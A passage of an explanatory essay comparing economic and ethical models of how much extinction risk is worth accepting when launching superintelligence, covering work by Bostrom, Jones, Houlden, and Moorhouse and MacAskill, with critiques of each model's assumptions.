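If the risk starts at 50 per cent, removing suffering and drudgery is enough to halve the wait before launch. But if it starts at 80 per cent, even unlimited quality of life doesn't justify launching at once. When life after AI would be that good, people mostly want to live to see it, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than the value of success falls through deaths and discounting. At a risk of 80 per cent, a year of safety work raises the chance of success from 20 to 24 per cent, an increase of a fifth, while deaths and discounting reduce the value of success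 by only about a twentieth.

People may also value their first extra century more than their tenth. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even with a small bonus. Bostrom accounts for this caution by raising quality-adjusted life to the power of 0.74, a value based on research in health economics. A life 35 times as long then counts as about 14 times as good. In the simple rule, the threshold for longer life of unchanged quality falls from 97.1 to 92.8 per cent, which is still very high. However, research on ordinary lifespans is weak evidence of how much people would value a thirteenth century of life.

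His more detailed models distinguish the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety work to progress fastest just after researchers have the real system to study, so the best plan in these models is often to build AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it, or longer if safety tests go badly. This result depends on his guess about when progress would be fastest. The plan also requires developers to stop when competitors have most to gain from continuing.

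A medical breakthrough could also change the timing. Bostrom calculates that if treatments were about to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent, people could wait 50 years with a lower risk of dying than they now face over the next 10. Slowing ageing with ordinary medicine or more limited AI would therefore weaken the case for a large gamble on superintelligence.

He warns that real pauses could go wrong. A government might exempt the military, a ban might push research into less cooperative countries, or a temporary pause might become permanent. He doesn't think his models justify any particular policy by themselves.

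### What the rule leaves out

Bostrom notes that *x* could also stand for the expected share of people who die when superintelligence is launched. Under the rule, a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Critics point out that almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. They add that the first is probably even worse, because the survivors in the second could have children and rebuild.

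Bostrom replied that the rule identifies only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he didn't mean to show that such a risk is acceptable. He also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. The first reply is fair, but it means that nobody should treat 97 per cent as a guide to action. The second is less convincing when a company launches a system that it expects to kill people, because the company is then doing more than allowing progress.

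The rule also ignores everyone not yet born. Bostrom, who has written about future generations elsewhere, acknowledges that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays made extinction less likely. He leaves future people out here to examine one moral perspective at a time. That is reasonable, as long as readers don't mistake the result for an overall verdict.

Many people alive today care about what happens after they die. They may want their grandchildren to have happy lives, or humanity to continue. Bostrom replies that people also love their elderly parents, who can't wait long for better medicine. He thinks concern for parents and concern for grandchildren may roughly cancel out. This works for relatives who are already alive, but people who want humanity to survive for thousands of years have no obvious matching reason to favour haste.

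Even a modest concern for later generations would mean a much longer wait. In the earlier example with a 50 per cent initial risk that falls by 5 per cent a year, the best wait for people now alive was 8.8 years. If these people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations, developers could wait almost 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to about 16 per cent.

Death is also not the worst possible outcome. A successful launch might give the illustrative person 1,400 years at 1.6 times her present quality, worth 2,240 of her present years. Suppose that a failed one instead left her in lasting servitude as bad as the good outcome is good, at −2,240. Launching is then worthwhile only if

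(1 − *x*) × 2,240 − *x* × 2,240 > 40

which is true when *x* is below 49.1 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent if failure only kills her. A small risk of something much worse than death could therefore matter more than any uncertainty about how good success would be.

Averages also hide disagreements between people. Suppose that a launch would give everyone 60 years at a ratio of 1.6. An old woman with ten years left would gain on average at any risk below 90 per cent, but a student who already expects 60 years would gain only if the risk were below 37.5 per cent. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour launching sooner.

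The rule requires present life to have positive value, so it gives no meaningful threshold for a man whose days total −8 because of severe depression. His suffering is an urgent reason to look for better treatments, but those would not have to endanger anyone else.

### More consumption or more life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones studies a similar choice, but measures the benefits of AI mainly by how much people can consume. In his simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. He calls the risk figures completely made up, and uses them to see which assumptions most affect the result.

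The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more, and they lose more if they die. They should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times their yearly consumption, because the 10 per cent growth is 10 times the 1 per cent risk.

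If using AI carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, people should use AI for 40 years. Consumption then rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is about 33 per cent. People should stop sooner if the value of extra consumption falls faster as they get richer. Economists measure how fast it falls with a number called γ (gamma), which is 1 for the logarithm. At γ = 2, people should stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, even if γ is 1.

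A second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because welfare has a maximum. Jones (2025) illustrates this in a set of slides by saying that we don't need a fourth flat-screen television. Longer life can justify a larger risk, because a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

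We can express Jones's assumptions as quality ratios. On his scale, present American life is worth 6 units a year. At γ = 2, infinite consumption would raise this to 7, so life could become at most 7/6, or about 1.17, times as good as it is now. At γ = 3, the maximum is 1.08. Both limits are below 1.3, the cautious estimate of the ratio if the illustrative person's bad hours became neutral. With logarithmic welfare, however, a 55-fold rise in consumption would make life worth 10 units a year, a ratio of about 1.67.

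Jones's caution is therefore convincing if AI mostly makes people richer. It applies much less to a future in which medicine cures chronic pain and depression, because the benefits of those cures need not diminish the way the benefits of buying more goods do. His model includes longer life but has no separate term for feeling better.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, points out that the economy would also grow without advanced AI. Allowing for ordinary growth of 2 per cent shortens the best period of use from 37 years to 15 in one nearly logarithmic case, and makes AI not worth using in another. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that makes AI 5 or 10 per cent safer. The pause raises welfare by up to 3.3 per cent in some cases and lowers it slightly in most others, where the delay reduces welfare more than the added safety increases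 it.

Unlike Bostrom, Jones counts people who will be born later, but he equates a 10 per cent chance of extinction with the death of 10 per cent of the population. He accepts that many people regard extinction as worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

The case for spending on safety depends less on these disagreements. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. If the danger is spread over twenty years, that could justify spending 5 per cent of national income a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the paper's scenarios, at least 1 per cent is justified even if future generations count for nothing. According to Stanford GSB (2026), that is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and some scenarios support over 20 per cent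 of national income. Someone who expects an extremely good future has even more reason to pay for protection, because they have more to lose.

### Whether a good future is good enough

Bostrom's rule compares success with ordinary life today, but we can also compare a good future with the best one. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy and free people. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose might regard this as close to ideal and see little reason to gamble on anything better.

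On views that count scale, common-sense utopia could achieve a tiny fraction of the possible value, because many more people could exist, even if their lives were no better. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If equal amounts of flourishing always add equal value, a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one part in 20 billion of the value of the best future. On that assumption, common-sense utopia achieves far less, because it stays near one star.

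An uncapped measure of this kind can favour extraordinary gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble that has a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. An uncapped measure ranks the gamble far higher. Many people find this ranking fanatical, and it is a good reason to consider capped measures, on which a sufficiently good future is already near the maximum.

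They give illustrative values for three measures, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They also describe two strategies. The cautious one has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of the best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the expected values are as follows:

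| Measure of value | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Cautious strategy | Ambitious strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 0.0001 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Capped above and below | 0.8 | −1 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Capped above only | 0.8 | −10,000 | 0.77 | −999.3 |

The ambitious strategy scores higher on the uncapped measure because common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best future. With either cap on good outcomes, it scores lower. If bad outcomes have no cap, the ambitious strategy is catastrophic, and its 70 per cent chance of the best future makes almost no difference.

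Someone unsure which measure is right can't just average the rows, because setting the best future at 1 on every measure assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that other ways of putting the measures on a common scale can reverse the choice again, and they don't claim to know which way is correct.

A cap on value doesn't always make a good future easy to reach either. Suppose a common-sense utopia around one star is worth half of the maximum, and we cap good and bad things separately. By the same standard, one star's worth of misery subtracts half of the maximum, even in a civilisation with billions of flourishing galaxies. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the cap avoids this problem, but then a million galaxies of misery would cancel out a million of equally great happiness, and adding one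 common-sense utopia would raise the total from the level of extinction to half of the maximum. Both versions of the cap have results that are hard to accept, so the choice between capped and uncapped measures remains open.

### When one flaw spoils the rest

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that achieving most of the future's potential value may require getting many things right at once. A society whose people are content could still lose most of that value by treating digital minds badly, for instance, or by misunderstanding what makes a life go well. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

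With five factors, the average of each is 0.5, and the average value of the future is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

A future at the 75th percentile scores about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th scores about 0.48. A future with four perfect factors and a fifth at 0.1 scores only 0.1, although its factors average 0.82. A future with all five factors at 0.87 scores only about 0.5.

If this is roughly right, avoiding extinction may matter less than improving the future that follows. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving future has an average value of 0.03. The expected value is then 0.024. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.03, but doubling the value of a surviving future would raise it to 0.048. A very high upper bound is therefore a reason to slow down, if the extra time would help people make better decisions about what to build.

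The low average depends heavily on the assumptions. Nobody knows how many factors there are, and the average would be 0.25 with two factors but about 0.001 with ten. The factors are also unlikely to be independent, because a society with honest institutions and good judgment would probably do well on several of them. If all five always had the same value, the average would be 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17, more than five times as high as with independent factors. People will also try to avoid the worst mistakes. If the factors were independent but each fell between 0.5 and 1 instead, the average would be about 0.24.

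The model also leaves out futures that are worse than extinction. It multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so the product can't be negative, and even a world full of torture would score at least zero. Allowing negative factors wouldn't fix this, because the product of two negative numbers is positive, so a society that was terrible in two ways could score as well as one that was good in both. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider very bad futures elsewhere in the essay, but anyone using the toy model to decide how much risk to take would have to subtract the harm separately.
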